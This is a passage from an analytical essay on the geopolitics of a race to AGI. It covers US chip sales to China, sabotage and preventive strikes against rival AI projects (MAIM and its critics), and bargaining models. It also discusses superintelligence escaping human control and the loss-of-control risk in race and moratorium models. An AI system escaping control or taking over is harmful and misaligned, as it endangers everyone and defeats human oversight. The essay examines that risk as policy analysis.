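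China is the more important case, but the resemblance is weakest there. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. That summer it agreed to allow them again on condition that the government received 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government's share rising to 25 per cent. The Commerce Department issued rules in January 2026 for considering such sales case by case.

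China did not promise to limit its AI development in exchange for the chips. Its companies would pay for them, and part of the price would go to the US government, whereas in a buy-off the US would pay China. In July 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would come to rely on American technology. The Chinese authorities responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20.

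That response suggests that China may refuse chips or model access offered in exchange for stopping, even if the offer is generous, if it thinks the aim is to weaken its own industry. The American terms also changed three times between April and December 2025, and a rival asked to close its AI programme would need a supply that lasted much longer than that.

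## Stopping rivals by force

A leading state that cannot buy out its rivals may try to stop them by force, and a rival may use force against the leading state. RAND's paper *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* covers both cases. A state that has already developed AGI may attack to protect its new dominance, while a state that expects its competitor to win the race may attack to prevent that.

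If the leading state attacks, it has to hold its rival back until the monopoly is secure, which could take years. If the rival attacks, it only has to keep the lead from becoming decisive, so a delay of a few months may be enough if it catches up in that time. Either state might also attack because it fears an attack by the other.

### Degrees of coercion

Export controls are the mildest form of coercion and involve no violence. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such controls make a rival's programme slower and more expensive, but the rival keeps the chips it already owns, its researchers and its trained models. Controls also reduce what a rival can gain from theft. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that China's shortage of computing power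 might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

Delaney lists the forceful options in order of escalation: cyberattacks and covert sabotage, assassinations, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear weapons. He thinks China would be much less likely to take the later steps than the earlier ones. States routinely carry out cyberattacks on one another, but a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project would break with accepted conduct. Data centres have nevertheless become targets in war. In March 2026, while fighting the United States, Iran struck Amazon sites in Bahrain and the Emirates, although neither country has nuclear weapons.

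| Measure | Effect on the rival | Would the rival know who was responsible? | Main risk to the state using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Fewer and more expensive chips | Yes | The rival builds its own supply |
| Cyberattack | Interrupted or unreliable training | Often not | The rival finds and fixes the weakness |
| Covert sabotage | Damage to particular sites | Perhaps not | Exposure, then retaliation |
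| Conventional strikes | Loss of data centres and power supply | Yes | War |
| Open war | Defeat of the state that protects the programme | Yes | Nuclear retaliation |

Secrecy helps an attacker avoid retaliation, but it also weakens the attack as a threat. A rival that thinks its training run failed by accident has no reason to change its plans. To coerce a rival rather than just slow it down, a state has to let it know who attacked and what would make the attacks stop, which exposes the state to retaliation.

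### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of force in an AI race concerns attacks on the leading state. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which the threat of retaliation keeps either side from starting a nuclear war. The threat of sabotage would similarly deter states from seeking an AI monopoly. The strategy also includes staying competitive and controlling the spread of AI chips, mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors.

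*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why a threat of sabotage might be needed in a race. In its model, a state cannot make a global catastrophe less likely by holding back, so even a very severe expected disaster does not change its decision to deploy AGI. Sabotage would add a penalty that falls on the racing state itself. *Against racing to AGI* notes that mutual deterrence would also have the advantage of slowing both sides down, rather than speeding them up as a race does.

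MAIM works only if rivals see that a monopoly would endanger them, detect the attempt in time, can disable the project, and accept the risk of escalation. Delaney groups the argument into three claims and estimates a probability for each, taking the United States as the leading state and China as the attacker. He notes that the argument could apply to other pairs of states, and that Russia may have more reason to attack than China because it has no other way to compete in AI.

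#### Seeing the danger

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, states have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. The AI itself threatens everyone if the rival loses control, and otherwise the rival can use it against other states.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning either the end of Communist Party rule or the loss of China's position as a great power. He allows for two reasons why China might be less alarmed. One is Fearon's point that nuclear weapons would remain very hard to neutralise. The other is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may spend its effort on other kinds of AI and be taken by surprise.

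Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, similarly reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of serious strategic disadvantage. They see a more gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The first premise is therefore a forecast of what Chinese leaders will come to believe. Delaney expects their awareness to grow as AI has larger real-world effects.

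#### Detecting the attempt in time

China has strong reasons to watch American AI projects, and Delaney thinks US security is probably too weak to hide technical progress. The speed of progress is a greater difficulty for MAIM. If AI improves too quickly, China may not notice until it is too late, and if it improves slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. MAIM works best between these extremes, where the transition takes months to years and, Delaney thinks, China would have time to respond.

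But China would also have to decide when to act. An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event. The leading state could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold.

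Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to the critics. Delaney, who draws on the whole exchange, gives two answers to the objection that there is no clear threshold. First, an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if incursions always went unpunished. Second, attacks can show where the line is, because China would probably start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time to negotiate.

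The comparison with NATO is of limited help because Russia and NATO both know where the border is and can track an aircraft crossing it, even though Russia may not know how NATO will respond. In AI, the leading state and its rival may disagree about whether anyone has crossed a line. Gradual escalation is the better answer, provided that the leading state recognises the early attacks as warnings.

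#### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy. Delaney agrees that it is feasible today, since a small number of large sites provide much of the computing power for advanced AI. Protecting these sites would take the leading state time and money, and its rival could use that time to catch up. A suspected intrusion could also make the leading state unwilling to trust its own models in military operations, and it would have to use them there to gain a decisive advantage.

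Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, had earlier challenged the credibility of the threat in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Mazarr restates their objection, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The two sides have different tasks in mind. Destroying a country's capacity to develop AI might require hitting hundreds of targets, while delaying its most advanced project might require far fewer. Delaney counts the attacks as successful if they set American AI back by at least six months. Mazarr's objection therefore applies much more strongly to a leading state trying to remove a rival permanently than to a state that is behind and trying to catch up.

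Sabotage may also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that large state-backed AI projects will have much better security than today's projects. The leading state could move its computing underground or spread training across many sites. If it blocked cyberattacks and sabotage, rivals could deter it only by threatening missile strikes.

#### Accepting the risk of escalation

A state that values its independence above everything may take large risks to keep it, and China would have reason to distrust American promises of good behaviour. But China would also have to expect retaliation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and an attack on AI infrastructure could look more serious than the attacker intended, because the same data centres support the economy and the armed forces. China might also see no need to attack if it expected to stay close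 behind by copying American models. Delaney puts the chance of attacks that cause a six-month delay at about 60 per cent if China fears disempowerment.

The United States would then have to choose between slowing down and escalating. Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would back down. American voters would probably care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a China frightened enough to attack might also agree to limit its own AI. But American leaders might see any concession as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing because many of its past "final warnings" led to little.

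Multiplying the three estimates (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, the chance would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements about events with no close precedent, but they suggest that a government should neither count on MAIM to prevent a monopoly nor rule out that it could.

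### A balance on a hair trigger

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could make war more likely even if every threat were credible. He and his colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's AI programme with near-paranoia, ready to attack over evidence it could easily misread.

He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which was stable because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither could gain by attacking. MAIM requires each side to remain able and willing to attack first. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack, which would give the leading state a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

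Better protection against cyberattacks could make this worse. If they stopped working, a rival would have to choose between accepting the leading state's monopoly and firing missiles at its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* calls that situation dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might prefer AI companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and disrupt a project without missiles. Building data centres far from cities and military bases would reduce the number of people an attack killed.

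A government that wanted to win the race would do nearly the opposite. It would harden its data centres, prepare to spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation for any attack. A rival could easily think it was preparing for a monopoly, even if the government only wanted to protect its companies.

Mazarr proposes that states protect themselves without racing for dominance. He expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different rates across fields, so that no single moment would give one state control over the others. His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack each other's AI programmes with good intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI, and systems that can survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilient AI infrastructure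 to deter conflict, and take the nuclear balance of the Cold War as their model.

This approach is safer than MAIM if Mazarr is right about gradual progress. But if progress is sudden, resilience could protect the leading state while it completes its monopoly. Someone who fears a sudden transition will therefore value the ability to sabotage a project more than Mazarr does, despite the risk of accidents. Delaney adds that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future under one state would be than a shared one.

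### When a preventive attack is likely

MAIM rests on the assumption that the main danger comes from a rival trying to prevent a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, instead think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, though they consider war unlikely in absolute terms. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that finding.

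Their framework starts from the idea that a state attacks when it expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and thinks force can stop the shift with acceptable losses. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables they consider.

The pressure to attack a rival depends partly on how leaders expect AGI to change the balance of power. It is greatest if they believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. It is weaker if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind then has time to respond.

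The case for force also depends on how much an attack would achieve. If developing AGI requires a few enormous data centres, destroying them could set a programme back substantially. Destroying them would achieve less if progress depends more on new algorithms than on computing power. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that no single site is essential.

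Using force against a rival can lead to retaliation, escalation and lost trade, and these risks differ greatly between a cyberattack and a missile strike. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes three ways to discourage an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and offering the potential attacker something better. Threats of punishment work poorly against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish. The leading state may therefore be tempted by sabotage even when it would never consider a strike.

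Finally, leaders consider whether they will face conflict with the rival anyway, either a war or extreme demands once the rival is stronger. If a government expects to fight eventually, it has a reason to fight while its position is better. The United States is unlikely to attack a British AI programme, however advanced, because it does not expect a war with Britain, but it might judge the same programme in China very differently.

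These variables suggest that preserving a monopoly could be a more likely motive than preventing one. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. AGI might also give the state that has it better tools for the attack and a better defence against retaliation. However, a state with a secure lead may feel safe enough to wait.

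Beliefs strongly influence all four variables. Clark therefore concludes that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could increase the risk of war, but that keeping them uninformed is hard to defend. MAIM has the same problem. Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies that would support MAIM, but in Burdette and Demelash's account, greater fear of AGI makes an attack more likely.

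### Attacking a programme that is hard to see

An attacker also has to choose when to strike. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2011) models how a new military technology could shift the balance of power and so cause a war before the shift happens. Bas and Coe's later model, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), adds uncertainty about how far a weapons programme has progressed. One state can invest in nuclear weapons, and the other can observe its efforts only imperfectly. If they have not agreed on a deal, the observing state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks.

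A simplified example shows why waiting can make sense. (This and the remaining numerical examples in this section are illustrations, not estimates.) Suppose an attack costs the leading state 20, and it would lose 100 if the rival finished its AI system. Each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the programme collapses without any attack. If the chance that it succeeds this year is s, attacking now costs 20, while waiting a year and then attacking if necessary has an expected cost of

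100s + 20(0.8 − s) = 16 + 80s

Waiting is cheaper as long as s is below 5 per cent. Once it rises above that, the leading state should attack.

The leading state can only estimate s. If it estimates 3 per cent when the true chance is 15 per cent, it waits, and the rival may finish without warning. It starts an unnecessary war if it estimates 10 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent. Both outcomes occur in Bas and Coe's model, in which governments act rationally on the information they have. Bas and Coe also found that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explained most historical confrontations between states seeking nuclear weapons and their potential attackers. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb more than a dozen times since 1941.

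Bas and Coe add that efforts to delay a programme, or to monitor it better, may encourage a state to start one. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* extends the warning to sabotage, missile defence and the capacity for preventive attack, which may discourage one state and encourage another. Better monitoring could encourage a rival if it let the observing state wait safely until the last moment. The rival could then work for years without being attacked, and might make a breakthrough that nobody noticed. Chip controls could have a similar effect, because a leading state that believes they have delayed its rival by several years has less reason to attack now. That makes the early stages of a programme safer for the rival.

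In their online appendix, Bas and Coe prove that once the rival in their model has the weapon, the two states settle peacefully in every period. The observing state keeps a share of the disputed benefits equal to its chance of winning a war plus the rival's cost of fighting. If it had a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would cost the rival 10 per cent of the benefits, it would keep 60 per cent.

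This last part of the model fits AI badly. A nuclear programme has a fairly clear end point, and the finished bomb protects its owner. An AI programme keeps improving, and a system that matches the leading state's today may be obsolete a year later. The leading state could therefore still have reasons to attack long after its rival built a powerful system. AI progress is also harder to observe, so mistaken attacks and surprises should both be more common than with nuclear weapons, unless the two sides find better ways to show each other what they have.

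### Why force may only buy time

Even a successful strike leaves much of an AI programme intact. It can destroy buildings, chips and power supplies, but researchers still know how to build the systems and may have copies of the trained models elsewhere. Published research remains available to everyone. Delaney estimates that even nuclear use, the most severe step on his list, would set AI development back by years.

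Suppose the rival is 4 months behind the leading state, and a strike delays it by another 12 months. The leading state then has a head start of 16 months. But it needs 18 months without a rival to make its monopoly permanent, for example by building defences and gaining the ability to stop any new programme. The rival catches up 2 months too early, so the leading state faces all the consequences of an attack without securing a monopoly.

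Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| What happens | Head start | Compared with the 18 months needed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 months | 14 months short |
| One strike delays the rival by 12 months | 16 months | 2 months short |
| The rival uses hidden copies and loses only 6 months | 10 months | 8 months short |
| The strike costs the rival 12 months, but retaliation costs the leading state 5 | 11 months | 7 months short |
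| A second strike delays the rival by another 4 months | 20 months | 2 months to spare |

The leading state would not know in advance how long a strike would delay its rival. Suppose a delay of 10 months and a delay of 18 are equally likely, and the state already leads by 4 months. The average delay of 14 months would give it a head start of 18, which is exactly enough. But the actual head start would be either 14 months, which is too short, or 22, which is long enough, so the plan would fail half the time.

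A second strike could close the gap, but it would probably be harder than the first. The rival would have moved its remaining computers, hidden copies of its models and prepared to retaliate. It would also have less doubt about the leading state's intentions. To keep the rival down for 18 months, the leading state might have to attack repeatedly, and each new attack would risk war.

The leading state could also try to prolong the effect of a single strike. Chips are slow to replace, and export controls would extend the delay, especially if every country that makes advanced chips took part. Without such controls, a strike that destroyed chips might set the rival back only briefly while it bought new ones.

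The same figures give the rival a stronger reason to attack, because a short delay is worth much more to the state that is behind. If the rival strikes first and delays the leading state by 6 months, the rival goes from 4 months behind to 2 months ahead. It needs a delay of only 4 months to draw level, while the leading state needs at least 14 to secure its monopoly. Both would face the same danger of escalation.

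A leading state could use the 16 months for bargaining instead. The strike would have reduced what the rival could expect from its own programme, so the rival might accept a smaller payment to stop. However, the leading state would be making its offer to a government it had just attacked, which would be trying to rebuild and would have good reason to fear another attack.

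## How the size of the expected gains affects the choice

Forecasts of what advanced AI will be worth range from a modest rise in national income to many times today's world output. A larger prize gives the leading state more reason to fight for a monopoly, but also more to share with a rival that stands aside. In the simplest version of Fearon's model these two effects cancel out. The outcome then depends on how far the rival trusts the leading state to pay, how much of the prize a war would destroy, whether the two governments want wealth or power, and how likely the AI is to escape human control. (The worked examples in this section are illustrations, not estimates.)

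### How large the gains might be

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that the world would have to be 50 to 75 times richer than in 2017 to give everyone $40,000 a year from 5 per cent of its output. That requires about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the economy might double every year or even every month once software copies of human brains can do human work. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

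Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration in growth. It tentatively argues that growth could keep speeding up, because AI would let a country turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output.

The value of a monopoly, V, is very large only if the winner can keep most of the growth in the world economy for itself. If AI made every country 64 times richer no matter who built it first, winning the race would bring little extra.

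### Larger gains need more trust

In the base example, the leading state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost it 10 and the rival 20. If the rival trusts the leading state completely, a deal saves the two sides a combined 30 whether V is 200 or 20,000.

Now suppose the leading state can pay only after it has secured the monopoly. The rival believes with probability q that the money will come, and expects nothing otherwise. A promise of x is then worth qx to the rival, and this has to match the (1 − p)V − C_R that it expects from war. The leading state will promise at most (1 − p)V + C_L, since it would rather fight than pay more. A deal therefore needs

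q ≥ ((1 − p)V − C_R) / ((1 − p)V + C_L)

| Value of the monopoly (V) | Least the rival would accept if it trusted the promise | Most the leading state would pay | Saved by avoiding war | Lowest q that allows a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 380 | 410 | 30 | 0.93 |
| 20,000 | 3,980 | 4,010 | 30 | 0.99 |

At V = 200 the rival can be quite suspicious and still prefer the deal, because war would cost it half of what it could expect to win. At V = 20,000 the cost of war hardly matters to either side. If the rival sees a 1 per cent chance that a payment of 4,010 won't be made, the payment is worth about 40 less to it, which is more than the whole saving from avoiding war.

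The leading state cannot get around this by promising more. A government that meant to keep its word would not offer 100 when V is 200, because it would do better by fighting, but one that meant to break its word could offer any sum. An unusually generous offer might therefore make the rival more suspicious.

Paying part of the money in advance helps only a little when the prize is large. At V = 2,000, an advance of 100 would lower the required q from 0.93 to 0.90. To lower q much further, the leading state would have to pay almost the full 380 before the monopoly had earned anything, and it may not have that much.

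These results depend on the costs of war staying fixed while the prize grows, but states may fight harder for a more valuable one. If both sides' costs rose in proportion to V, the required q would stay at 0.40 however large the prize became.

### When war destroys part of the prize

A war over AI could destroy chips, data centres, power stations and the factories that make advanced chips. Suppose it destroys a quarter of the prize, on top of the fixed costs. The winner then gets only 0.75V, while a peaceful deal preserves all of V. The rival would accept 0.15V − 20, the leading state would pay up to 0.4V + 10, and the condition becomes

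q ≥ (0.15V − 20) / (0.4V + 10)

The required q rises from 0.11 at V = 200 to 0.35 at 2,000 and 0.37 at 20,000, but never exceeds 0.375, however large V becomes. The saving from peace now grows with the prize, from 80 at V = 200 to 5,030 at V = 20,000, so a rival that thinks the leading state will probably cheat might still take the deal.

Even fairly limited destruction makes a difference:

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Limit of the required q as V grows |
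|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.17 |

How much of AI's value a war would destroy depends on when the gains arrive. Losing the main data centres could wipe out a large part of that value if most of it comes within a few years, but if most comes much later, the winner can rebuild in time. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A state that expected to use the rest might see the loss of some data centres as a short delay.

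Patience therefore matters a lot. If a government values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of its value today, a three-year delay would reduce the value of the gains to that government by about 27 per cent. At 99 per cent, the loss would be about 3 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who expect AI to extend their lives greatly might care more about the distant future. Such leaders would be less deterred by a war that merely delayed the gains, though a war that might kill them or end their state would still put everything at risk.

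### When extra wealth matters less and less

So far, both sides have treated a gain of 2,000 as ten times better than a gain of 200. Most people do not value money this way. With logarithmic preferences, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from 1 to 2 matters as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

Suppose both states have such preferences, the loser of a war keeps wealth of 1, and war has no other costs. The leading state then values its 80 per cent chance of winning V as much as receiving V^0.8 for certain, and the rival values its 20 per cent chance as much as receiving V^0.2 for certain. At V = 100, the leading state would concede up to 60 per cent of the prize to avoid war, while the rival would accept as little as 2.5 per cent. At V = 10,000, the figures are 84 per cent and 0.06 per cent.

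Trust also matters less as V grows if a broken promise would leave the rival with 1, as defeat would. The required q then falls from 0.22 at V = 100 to 0.20 at V = 10,000. But a broken promise could be worse than defeat if the leading state stripped a disarmed rival of nearly everything. If the rival were left with only 0.01, the required q at V = 10,000 would be 0.47.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of chapter 14, he thought people might agree to share the gains more easily than one would expect, because they benefit less from extra resources the more they have. But he allowed that this could change if, for example, money could buy more years of life, which people might always want even when they have no time for more entertainment.

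Bostrom also favoured agreeing early, while nobody knows who will win. Two states with logarithmic preferences would each value an even chance of winning 10,000 at only 100, so both would do far better by splitting it and taking 5,000 each. But few governments take the question seriously that early. He suggested starting with a general principle that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

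Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power. They say most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's. They also consider a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether such a state gave 0.1 or 10 per cent might matter less than whether it gave anything.

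A government's returns from extra wealth may fall much more slowly than a person's, because it can spend on hundreds of millions of citizens, its armed forces and projects that no household could afford. Chapter 5 of Bostrom's book lists reasons why a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to take over the world, including limited ambitions, uncertainty and the cost of a takeover, though these might not restrain a few ambitious leaders.

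Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same summary, thought many of Bostrom's proposals depended on AI being easy to improve quickly. If progress is slow and difficult, a highly secretive international project makes less sense. He also doubted that a simple arms race model fits AI, since companies may have commercial reasons to invest in safety.

### Wealth, rank and security

Diminishing returns make sharing easier only if both sides mainly want wealth. Two countries cannot both be the most powerful, even if both become ten times richer. If each cares only about its share of the total, a hundredfold increase in V makes neither better off. The only benefit of peace is then avoiding the losses of war, which become small compared with what is at stake.

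Security is also hard to buy. A rival might become very rich under an American monopoly while depending on the United States not to attack it or take its wealth. More money would make the rival safer only if it could pay for a defence, and the purpose of the monopoly might be to make that impossible.

Forethought's argument about economic growth shows how wealth and rank can come apart. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays constant. Under the kind of growth Forethought considers, a country's growth rate rises with its output. An economy that starts at Y₀ then reaches

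Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k sets the speed. Suppose one bloc starts at 60 and the rest of the world at 40, and they first grow at 5 and 3.3 per cent a year. After 10 years they are at 120 and 60. After 18 years they are at 600 and 100, and the larger bloc's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. (The formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, so it can describe only a limited period.)

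A country can gain dominance this way without attacking anyone, but it needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70 per cent.

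The leading country would also have to stop others from copying its technology. That could be difficult because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so much of the new machinery would probably be built abroad. For example, American companies would compete to sell AI services to a German factory, whose owners could learn from what they bought. Cutting off trade to prevent this might at first reduce output several-fold. Forethought thinks a leading state might accept that loss if growth were fast enough to recover it quickly, but is unsure whether any country would manage to prevent copying.

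A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to slow sharply once AI systems do the research, since few people would then know anything worth leaking. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless someone attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo.

That condition is the difficult part. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a rival can foresee how such growth would affect its position. Suppose trade with the leading state raises a rival's output from 20 to 200 while world output rises from 100 to 20,000. The rival is ten times richer, but its share of world output has fallen from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. A government interested in living standards would be pleased, but one that expected the leading state to turn its economy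 into military power might prefer to attack while it still could.

The lead might also become permanent. In Forethought's account, other countries would eventually catch up with a country that stopped growing when it reached the limits of technology, unless it had already claimed most of the solar system's resources. A promise of temporary dominance would therefore be harder to believe if space resources mattered.

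### Racing when control may fail

The calculations so far assume that whoever wins the race controls the AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose once that control is in doubt. The paper adopts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, without defending them, and asks what else would follow. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

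They find three dangers:

- **War.** Rivals might attack an American project, for much the same reasons as in MAIM. The United States could avoid this only if they failed to understand the danger, if it could hide its progress, or if they thought they could win themselves. In the last case the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.
- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very quickly to give its owner a decisive lead, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
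- **Concentrated power at home.** The few people in charge of such a system would have as large an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. In their numerical example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing the same as the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing no matter what the other did.

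With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 9 chance that the other will too. This threshold rises quickly with the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 2. If it were above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion therefore depends on the dangers of racing keeping that payoff low even when the potential gains are enormous.

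Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with its own survival may race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and considers that just as bad as losing control. It would then build, even though doing so might kill everyone. An agreement would change the decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent. Because that chance would not have to fall to zero, they think imperfect verification could be enough.

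One weakness of Katzke and Futerman's argument is that leaders may not share their country's interests. A president or party chief who expected to control the superintelligence might see concentrated power as a benefit. Another weakness is that a government unsure whether AI will bring a decisive advantage might keep racing as insurance, without accepting the assumptions that make the race look so dangerous. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument will not persuade a government that thinks it can manage the risk.

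### When a moratorium serves both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, estimate how bad a disaster would have to be before two self-interested states stopped racing. Each state chooses to race or pause. Racing improves its chance of finishing first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. The payoffs are

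- 1 for a state that wins safely
- 1 − W for a state that loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage
- −C for both states if the winner loses control

If W is 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0. If W is 0, both do equally well. C is how bad a disaster is relative to the value of a safe win, so if C is 3, one disaster cancels out the value of three safe wins.

A state's decision depends on L, its chance of losing if both states make the same choice. With W = 1 and a fairly low level of uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1 in the model's notation), their formulas reduce to two conditions. The state pauses if

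- C is at least 5.2L − 1, when the rival pauses
- C is at least 19.7L − 1, when the rival races

Four outcomes are possible, depending on C and on how far ahead the leading state is:

| Outcome | Range of C with even odds | Range of C if the leading state has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
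| The leading state pauses but its rival races ("Subversion") | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A large lead makes the leading state more willing to pause, because it would probably win without taking risks. But the rival may then race to overtake it, so the leading state could gain a great deal by paying the rival to pause as well.

Because C measures the harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning, larger gains make a moratorium less attractive unless the disaster also seems proportionally worse. Suppose the harm from a disaster is 300 and a safe win is worth 100. C is then 3, and two evenly matched states will pause if they trust each other. If a safe win is worth 1,000 instead, C falls to 0.3 and both states race.

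Sharing the gains, by contrast, makes a pause easier to agree on. If the loser were sure of getting 30 per cent of them, W would fall to 0.7. With even odds, the lowest C at which both states can agree to pause would then drop from 1.6 to 0.8. Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps, since sprinting ahead does less to guarantee a win. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers that threshold by about the same amount.

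Roussel and colleagues wrote partly in reply to critics who call a moratorium unrealistic. One such critic, the American Enterprise Institute, warned that a unilateral pause would give China an enormous advantage, and noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This objection holds in the model when C is low or when the leading state pauses alone, because racing is then the rival's best choice.

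In the model, two states that pause still produce a safe winner, who receives the full prize, so a "pause" resembles slow and perfectly safe development more than a ban. If a mutual pause halved the value of what followed, while a state that broke the pause could still win the full prize, the C needed at even odds would rise from 1.6 to 3.6.

The 15 per cent risk is another rough assumption. It draws on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, and the authors warn that such estimates are very uncertain. They also list several simplifications. The model has one round and two players, neither of which can keep developing while spending more on safety. It ignores domestic politics and assumes that both governments know the cost of disaster.

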